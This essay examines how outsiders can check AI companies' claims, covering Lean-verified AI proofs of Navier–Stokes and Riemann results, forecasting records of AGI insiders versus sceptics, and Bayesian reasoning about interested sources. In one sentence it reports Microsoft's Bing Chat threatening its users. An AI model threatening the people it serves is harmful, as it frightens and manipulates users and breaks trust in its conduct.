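Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a small program, called a kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, readers don't have to trust the company that produced it, though they still have to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result.

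In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But the proof checker Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. An expert would spot the error in two lines of code. However, a computer-checked proof of another famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

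OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September 2026, five days after launching Astra. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow under these equations could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize rules accept that version. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

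The Lean check shows that the theorem is true, but not how much help the system had. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours, and that Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that others had solved one like it. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, assigned more agents to the problem after an early success on a related one, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, and that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

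The rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on related equations with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen it, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The evidence is in OpenAI's records, so a proof checker can't resolve this dispute.

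A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof published beside it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result didn't match its written argument. The theorem still holds, but the paper's explanation of why it is true may not have been checked by a computer.

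In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it solved roughly 9%. This is extraordinary, but someone who saw only the 372 solutions might have guessed a much higher rate. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. These results are better evidence of generality than Navier–Stokes was, because they cover most areas of mathematics and didn't need a huge team of agents. But they are all mathematics, and most jobs have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

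Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Anthropic had the largest stake of all in November, when its shares went on sale to the public. On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof as Lean code, with no paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified that the proof was correct.

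They could work so quickly because the library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists many of these checks. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, which would be a concern if nobody else had repeated them.

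On the same day, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Another expert had been reading it for months. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Masullo had no company shares to promote. His proof was harder to check because it was in ordinary mathematical prose.

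Nobody yet understands the whole of Alpöge's proof, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have worked through OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Alpöge guided the model for months, so his proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis without success but had made progress on a related question.

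### What made a claim quick to check?

| Claim | What an outsider needed | Time until an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 shows sparks of AGI | The unreleased model and a definition | Never fully checked |
| o3 scores 25% on FrontierMath | The model and the private problems | Four months, on a different version |
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems | The papers GPT-5 had found | Almost immediate |
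| Reasoning models fail on hard puzzles | Access to the models | Days |
| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Access to the model and the private games | Same day |
| Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | The code and a large computer | One day |

Outsiders checked a claim quickly when they had the model, list of papers or proof behind it. It also helped if someone other than the announcer had already defined success. Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website, and the Lean library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge announced anything. The size of the announcer's stake made little difference, since some of the fastest checks were of claims that mattered a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

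Buzzard dismissed an earlier claim to have solved Navier–Stokes the day it appeared, because the Lean code posted with it didn't compile.

In the disputes over o3, the Erdős problems, Apple's puzzles and Astra's 7.8% comparison, the misleading part favoured the company that made the claim. We would expect this from motivated reasoning, though people also complain more when a company overstates its results than when it understates them.

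Checkers had much less success determining how a result came about. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. Outsiders can test many of the proofs for the others, but they have to rely on the company's account of how little help the model had.

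## Have people with a stake in AGI predicted worse than people without one?

If a stake in AGI biases people's thinking, those who stand to gain from it should expect it too soon and be wrong more often than people with nothing to gain. People who work on AGI have been more optimistic than others, but since 2022 some of the largest mistakes about AI's abilities have come from forecasters outside the field.

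### Do optimists choose the field?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, sorted public predictions by the kind of person who made them. For each prediction, it recorded the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. For predictions made since 2000, its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a median of 2033 for researchers working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists, and 2101 for everyone else.

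AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field. Suppose a hundred students read the same papers and guess when AGI will arrive, with their guesses spread evenly from 2030 to 2100. If only those who expect AGI before 2050 go to work on it, a survey of AGI researchers will find a median of about 2040. That is 25 years earlier than the median for the whole class, even though no student has changed their guess.

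AGI researchers had thought about the problem longest, so their earlier dates may also reflect better information. AI Impacts couldn't rule this out, and it listed wishful thinking as another possibility. The samples were also tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. A forecast of 2033 seemed optimistic in the 2000s, but it is now later than the dates many AI company leaders give.

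Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) gives only weak evidence for another suspicion, that AGI always seems to be about twenty years away. Such a date makes a researcher's work sound important, and few people will still be checking when it arrives. The paper examined 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. Of the 62 it classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, and the other two-thirds fell outside that range.

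Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, which would fit the comparison with religion. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a column recording how people reached their predictions as one recording who was an expert, so some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions properly, 10 to 25 years ahead was still the favourite range, but it was most popular among AGI researchers, with 54% of their predictions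 falling in it, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism.

### What researchers in general expected

Surveys of AI researchers in general should be less affected by this kind of selection. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, whereas a smaller group surveyed a year earlier had answered 2060.

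A thirteen-year change in a single year suggests that the earlier answers had little basis. The wording of the question also mattered. People who were asked to name the year by which they gave the milestone a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. That difference is about as large as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the older data.

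Researchers in general have made mistakes in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. However, of 18 tasks that appeared in both a 2016 survey and newer ones, researchers gave later dates for 15 in the newer surveys, so their 2016 predictions were probably too optimistic for some of them.

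Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey whose organisers concluded that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, meaning that people further from the research are more impressed by it. They also thought that a few powerful people were drowning out the varied views of other researchers. If they are right, company leaders' optimism is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

### The 2022 tournament

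To find out whether specialists are better informed or just more hopeful, researchers need specialists and outsiders to answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 people to do this between June and October 2022. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in past forecasting tournaments. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

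By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results in AI, all of which happened:

| Result in AI | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 25.0% | 7.2% |
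| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the olympiad result an 8.6% chance, so they don't deserve much credit for that forecast. The four results are also closer to one surprise than to four, because better language models made all of them more likely.

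Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

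In both fields, then, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, but it is also possible that specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field and that in AI the hopeful forecasts happened to be more accurate.

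"Domain expert" is also only a rough stand-in for someone with a stake in AGI. A professor can be an AI expert without owning shares in an AI company. Superforecasters have reputations to protect too, and they have often done well by expecting little to change. In this tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to do better than they would have by always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little to change is much less useful when a technology is improving quickly.

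### The panel that began in 2025

In June 2025, the institute started a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, helped fund the study.

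Murphy and colleagues compared these types of expert and found small differences in their forecasts that were rarely statistically significant. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a stake in AI affects forecasts, and people in industry didn't stand out. But it could easily have missed a modest bias. Only 57 of the 277 experts in the second round worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and some of them may have had little to gain from AGI.

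Company leaders did stand out, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 when most of the panel disagreed. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would look most like a scenario of rapid progress, which resembled some of the leaders' claims. They gave a 28% chance to progress levelling off near where it was in 2025. If the leaders are too optimistic, their optimism may have more to do with running a company or speaking to investors than with working in the industry.

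In August and September 2025, the panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result, and in November an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

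The median forecast wasn't wrong, since it gave a solution a 60% chance over fifteen years. But spread evenly, that is only 4% a year, so even one solution in the first year or so would have surprised most of the panel. The experts also expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI had paid for, and members of the public expected 50%. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had scored above 75% even on the hardest tier.

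Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard coding problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had collectively solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

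Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares ratings that the same panel members gave nine months apart, the second time in the spring of 2026. They rated the likely importance of AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means as important as credit cards and 8 means as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. If the experts' higher ratings had come only from their stake in AI, it would be odd for new evidence to move the superforecasters towards them.

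On one measure, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups thought the longest task AI could complete at that reliability at the end of 2026 would take a person about three and a half hours. METR published a result of just over three hours while the survey was still open.

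None of this made the panel expect AGI within a few years. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The definition was demanding, though, because it required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Greg Brockman could therefore believe that AGI had arrived in September 2026 without disagreeing with the panel about when AI would meet that definition.

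### What the 76% doubted

In a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (quoted in Salvaggio, 2025, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*). About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and a fifth in corporate research.

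This question was about a method, not a date, so it doesn't support the title of Salvaggio's article. A researcher who expected a new idea to bring AGI by 2028 would belong to the 76%. The scope of "current approaches" is also unclear. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 were language models that had practised solving problems at length and sometimes worked in teams of thousands. A researcher answering in early 2025 might have called that either scaling up or something new.

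People also chose which parts of the survey to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warned about the resulting bias in the embodied AI section. The 76% may therefore reflect the views of the people who cared most about AGI. Still, a large group of mostly academic researchers doubted the strategy on which AI companies were spending most of their money. Nobody has yet proved them wrong about AGI, although scaling has achieved much more than many researchers expected.

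### Scoring leaders and sceptics

Company leaders have the clearest stake in AGI, but they rarely take part in forecasting tournaments, so we have to judge them on their public statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. By September 2026, five had been graded, with one hit and four misses. The hit was the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and all four misses came from people with a stake in AI.

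Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time for Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. His prediction was wrong for programmers in general, though by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

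The fourth miss is debatable. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Many programmers did start to rely on agents in 2025, but there was little sign of change in most other jobs. Altman did better with the goal he announced that October, an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof that month was far beyond what an intern could do, although OpenAI's staff had helped the agents. OpenAI hadn't said how to test whether an assistant had reached an intern's level, so counting this as a hit is also partly a matter of opinion.

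Some predictions are too vague to score, such as Altman's statement that we will see billion-dollar companies with ten employees "pretty soon". In late 2025, LEAP asked experts about a more precise and more extreme version, in which three companies with five or fewer full-time employees each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032.

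Sceptics have a mixed record too. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus published an essay about AI hitting a wall. He did better with his forecast for 2024, when he expected price wars, no massive advance and no reliable fix for models' false statements. Most of that forecast was correct, although OpenAI announced o3 in the last two weeks of the year.

Having a stake in AI doesn't always make someone optimistic about current methods. In early 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions easily. LeCun favoured a different approach to AI, so he also had a professional interest in the limits of language models.

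The forecaster Robert de Neufville is a rare example of someone who publicly corrected his own sceptical claim within a year. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close. He had been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gave him a reason to say so, but AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament at the time.

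80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, compared company leaders with four other groups of forecasters. It concluded that the leaders had been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they had historically been too optimistic. The predictions above roughly fit this. The leaders mostly expected things too early, and several of the sceptics' worst mistakes were about what the technology couldn't do.

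### A forecaster with a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has an unusually direct financial stake in his AGI forecast being right. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He then started an investment fund of the same name, which bets on companies likely to gain from AI's growth.

Aschenbrenner's essay is detailed enough to score. He forecast enormous growth in spending on computing, and spending grew even faster. He expected models to outperform college graduates across much office work by 2025 or 2026, and they were on course to do so by mid-2026. He wrongly expected freely available models to fall far behind, but the best Chinese ones stayed only some months behind the leading American models. He also sketched a scenario in which a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from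 AI by about mid-2026. This was somewhat too early, as Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. His forecast of AGI by 2027 still has a year to run.

This is a better record than most people would have expected in 2024. The fund is also a sign that Aschenbrenner is sincere, because he loses money if AI disappoints. But a fund that owns chip makers and power companies can do well because investors believe AGI is coming, even if it never arrives, and a widely read essay can help persuade them. His most successful prediction was about spending, and a large enough group of believers could make that prediction come true.

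### Faster on tests than in hospitals

Outsiders have been slowest to anticipate progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. Epoch AI analysed how believers did on similar questions, using a survey that asked 421 people to forecast 2025. The respondents were recruited mostly through the social media posts and newsletter of a website about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

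| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

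These forecasts for the five benchmarks were good, and only the one for software repairs was noticeably too high. People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. But forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting ten, and there was no group of committed sceptics for comparison.

The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even if they had started from a better figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth expected by the more optimistic forecasters would have produced only $19.2 billion. So insiders have not been too optimistic about every kind of adoption.

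Revenue is weak evidence about jobs, though, because a company can buy a lot of AI without dismissing anyone. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that doesn't end until 2030. In late 2025 about 7% of new hires at the fifteen largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, down from 15% in 2023. Some of LEAP's forecasters blamed AI for low entry-level hiring and others blamed the economy. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% until 2040.

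The optimists' record so far looks weakest in medicine. Hinton underestimated how much of a radiologist's work would remain once a program could read scans. New drugs also need trials and approval, which take years however quickly AI designs a molecule. LEAP's experts disagreed widely about how much this would matter. A quarter thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be less than a tenth.

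An ordinary reason for this pattern is that people at AI companies can see the next model before anyone else, which helps them predict its test scores but not what hospitals, regulators and employers will do. They also have more reason to be hopeful about those decisions, because their companies' valuations depend on what customers will eventually pay for.

### Choosing predictions afterwards

Anyone who already knows the results can choose examples that make either side look foolish. If someone makes twenty bold predictions, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true, about four probably will, and admirers can quote those while critics quote the rest. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Citing Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Musk's about superhuman AI makes insiders seem to exaggerate, while citing LeCun's table example and the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate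 makes outsiders seem to underestimate progress.

AI Forecast Ledger's score of one in five has this weakness because the Ledger chose the "loudest" predictions. The score also counts only settled predictions, so in 2026 it mostly reflects people who gave very early dates. Three of the six predictions listed as open were on track, and the score could change a lot in a few years.

The tournament and LEAP avoid this problem by fixing their questions in advance, but very few long-range forecasts have been settled. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Such independence is not easy to achieve, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted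 most of their own review, with people directing and checking the work.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

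## How can hype be separated from evidence?

A forecaster's record helps us decide how much to trust the next forecast, but most people who make claims about AI have never published a forecast that anyone could score. Many of their claims are also about systems that outsiders can't use yet. It would help to hear from someone who knows the system well and gains nothing from what we believe about it. Such people are rare, because most people who have seen an unreleased model work for the company that built it, and many own shares in the company.

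### Knowledge and interest come together

Suppose AI companies' staff expect AGI sooner than other people do. Owning company shares could explain this, and so could what they have seen at work. The two possible causes occur together so often that the data can't show which one is responsible, a problem statisticians call confounding. Asking more employees doesn't help, since most of them have both the knowledge and the shares.

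US senators had the same problem when they wanted to learn about AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The senators had a good reason to invite people who knew the technology, but the witnesses' accounts of AI's future also served as arguments for the kind of regulation the witnesses wanted. Leach isn't neutral either. She thinks language models only copy patterns and never learn, so she was unlikely to find the witnesses' more ambitious claims convincing.

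Companies also decide how much outsiders see. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) complains that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private: malicious people could use it, or it is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a particular document without reading it.

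Vague definitions and long delays also make it hard to separate hype from evidence. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang said in 2017 that it was possible "right now". Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities today, so Huang's admirers and critics can still disagree about whether he was wrong or just a few years early. To settle the argument, we would need to know exactly what he meant.

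Nobody can observe motives directly, so a definition of hype that doesn't depend on them is useful. Thais counts any claim about an AI system's performance as hype if neither careful experiments nor rigorous theory supports it. By this definition, a researcher who says that a model understands language, when it has only done well on a multiple-choice exam, is hyping it even if she is sincere. But a claim can be hype and still turn out to be true, as some promises about the perceptron did.

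### How medicine measured the problem

Drug companies also know more about their products than anyone else and profit if doctors believe in them. Medical researchers could measure the effect of this because other bodies, such as universities and governments, pay for drug trials too. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies with others. (Cochrane is an organisation that summarises medical evidence.)

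Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions matched their own results less often than those of independent studies did, so some of the bias probably came in when the researchers described their findings.

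Company-funded studies did at least as well as others on the usual checks of quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with an older model on ARC-AGI-3 was similarly unfair.

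The medical comparison is imperfect because companies choose which drugs to test, and if they choose well, their trials should succeed more often even without bias. But good choices wouldn't explain why the conclusions of their trials match the results less well. Researchers who study spin can also overstate findings. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, although the review rated its evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low.

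Nobody can make the same comparison for claims about AGI. Independent researchers can test the same drug as its manufacturer, but only OpenAI can train Astra, and no university has built a similar model to see whether its researchers would describe it more modestly. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can repeat particular tests, as Epoch AI did with o3. Someone could pair a few hundred scores announced by companies with independent scores obtained under the same settings, and calculate how much companies exaggerate on average. That average would still be little help in deciding how far to trust a claim that AGI has arrived, because such a claim depends on a judgment about many tests and on how AGI is defined.

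Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry, with the share exceeding a third in 2024. They didn't measure whether these papers were more favorable to companies or used more promotional language. They suggest that others use their data to test whether papers with industry authors present findings differently, or whether researchers publish differently after joining a company. The second test is better because it compares researchers with their earlier selves, although joining a company also changes what they know.

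### How much should an interest count?

Even without such data, we can calculate how a source's interests might affect the value of its announcements as evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has made a particular breakthrough, and that a neutral source would announce 90% of real breakthroughs and mistakenly announce 5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be real, and the source would announce 180 of them. It would also announce 40 of the 800 false ones. So 180 of its 220 announcements would be true, and hearing one should raise our estimate from 20% to 82%.

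If 200 of 1,000 apparent breakthroughs are real, an interested source might announce 95% of the real ones and 50% of the false ones. That makes 190 true announcements and 400 false ones, so hearing one should raise our estimate that a breakthrough is real from 20% to only 32%. The announcement is still evidence, because the source is more likely to make it when the breakthrough is real. If the source stays silent, our estimate should fall to about 2%, because the source would rarely keep quiet about a real breakthrough.

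The result depends heavily on how often the interested source announces a false breakthrough. This table keeps the other numbers the same:

| False breakthroughs that the source announces | Chance that an announced breakthrough is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 95% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row fits OpenAI or Nvidia. To find out, we would need to know how often each company announces a breakthrough when it has none, and a handful of well-known disputes can't show that. The 50% figure may be too harsh, because company-funded studies in medicine were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, whereas the interested source in the example announces false breakthroughs ten times as often as the neutral one. But these numbers measure different things, and drug companies have regulators who demand their data.

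Secrecy can also make a company's announcements uninformative. If a company hides half of its real breakthroughs from competitors and announces half of the false ones, our estimate stays at 20% whether or not it announces a breakthrough. Agreement between companies can mislead us too. If two interested sources independently announced the same breakthrough, our estimate would rise to 47%, but if the second only repeated the first, it would stay at 32%.

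We can do the same calculation for sceptics. If a critic dismisses 95% of false breakthroughs but also 50% of real ones, his dismissal should lower our estimate from 20% to 12%, and his acceptance should raise it to 71%. By this reasoning, Gary Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof was stronger evidence than another dismissal from him would have been. A campaigner who calls every new model dangerous tells us little by saying it about the next one.

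### What outsiders can use instead

Outsiders who don't know these rates can look for situations in which a false claim would be harder to make or easier to catch. One is a change in incentives, as when OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract. But such changes are rare, and other things usually change at the same time.

Comparing private statements with public ones can expose deliberate exaggeration. In the 1990s, lawsuits against American tobacco companies uncovered internal documents in which staff acknowledged dangers that the companies disputed in public. Court documents are a biased selection, since lawyers choose the ones that help their side, and executives who expect to be in court write more carefully. The comparison also can't identify people who sincerely believe their exaggerations.

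Public and private claims can sometimes be compared without a lawsuit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

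In this case the public version sounded less impressive than the private one. That may have suited Anthropic, which had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold. A company can gain by describing its progress as fast to investors and slow in a safety report, so we can't assume that its interests always favour exaggeration.

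Actions that require a company to give something up, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, are good evidence of sincerity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Its owners may believe strongly in their work, or they may expect a better offer later. Even sincere people can be wrong, and outsiders can't always confirm that a company gave anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes, but the public mostly has to take their word for it.

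People who register a forecast with a date and a test can't quietly change the question afterwards. Medical researchers similarly register trials and name the outcome they will measure. Registering forecasts works well for benchmark scores a year ahead but less well for AGI, because someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and the 2022 forecasting tournament left that decision to a single philosopher.

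Private test questions stop developers from training a model on the answers only if the developers can't see those answers. OpenAI could see the answers to most of FrontierMath. Even an independent examiner usually has to send the questions to the company's computers to test its model, and trust the company not to keep them.

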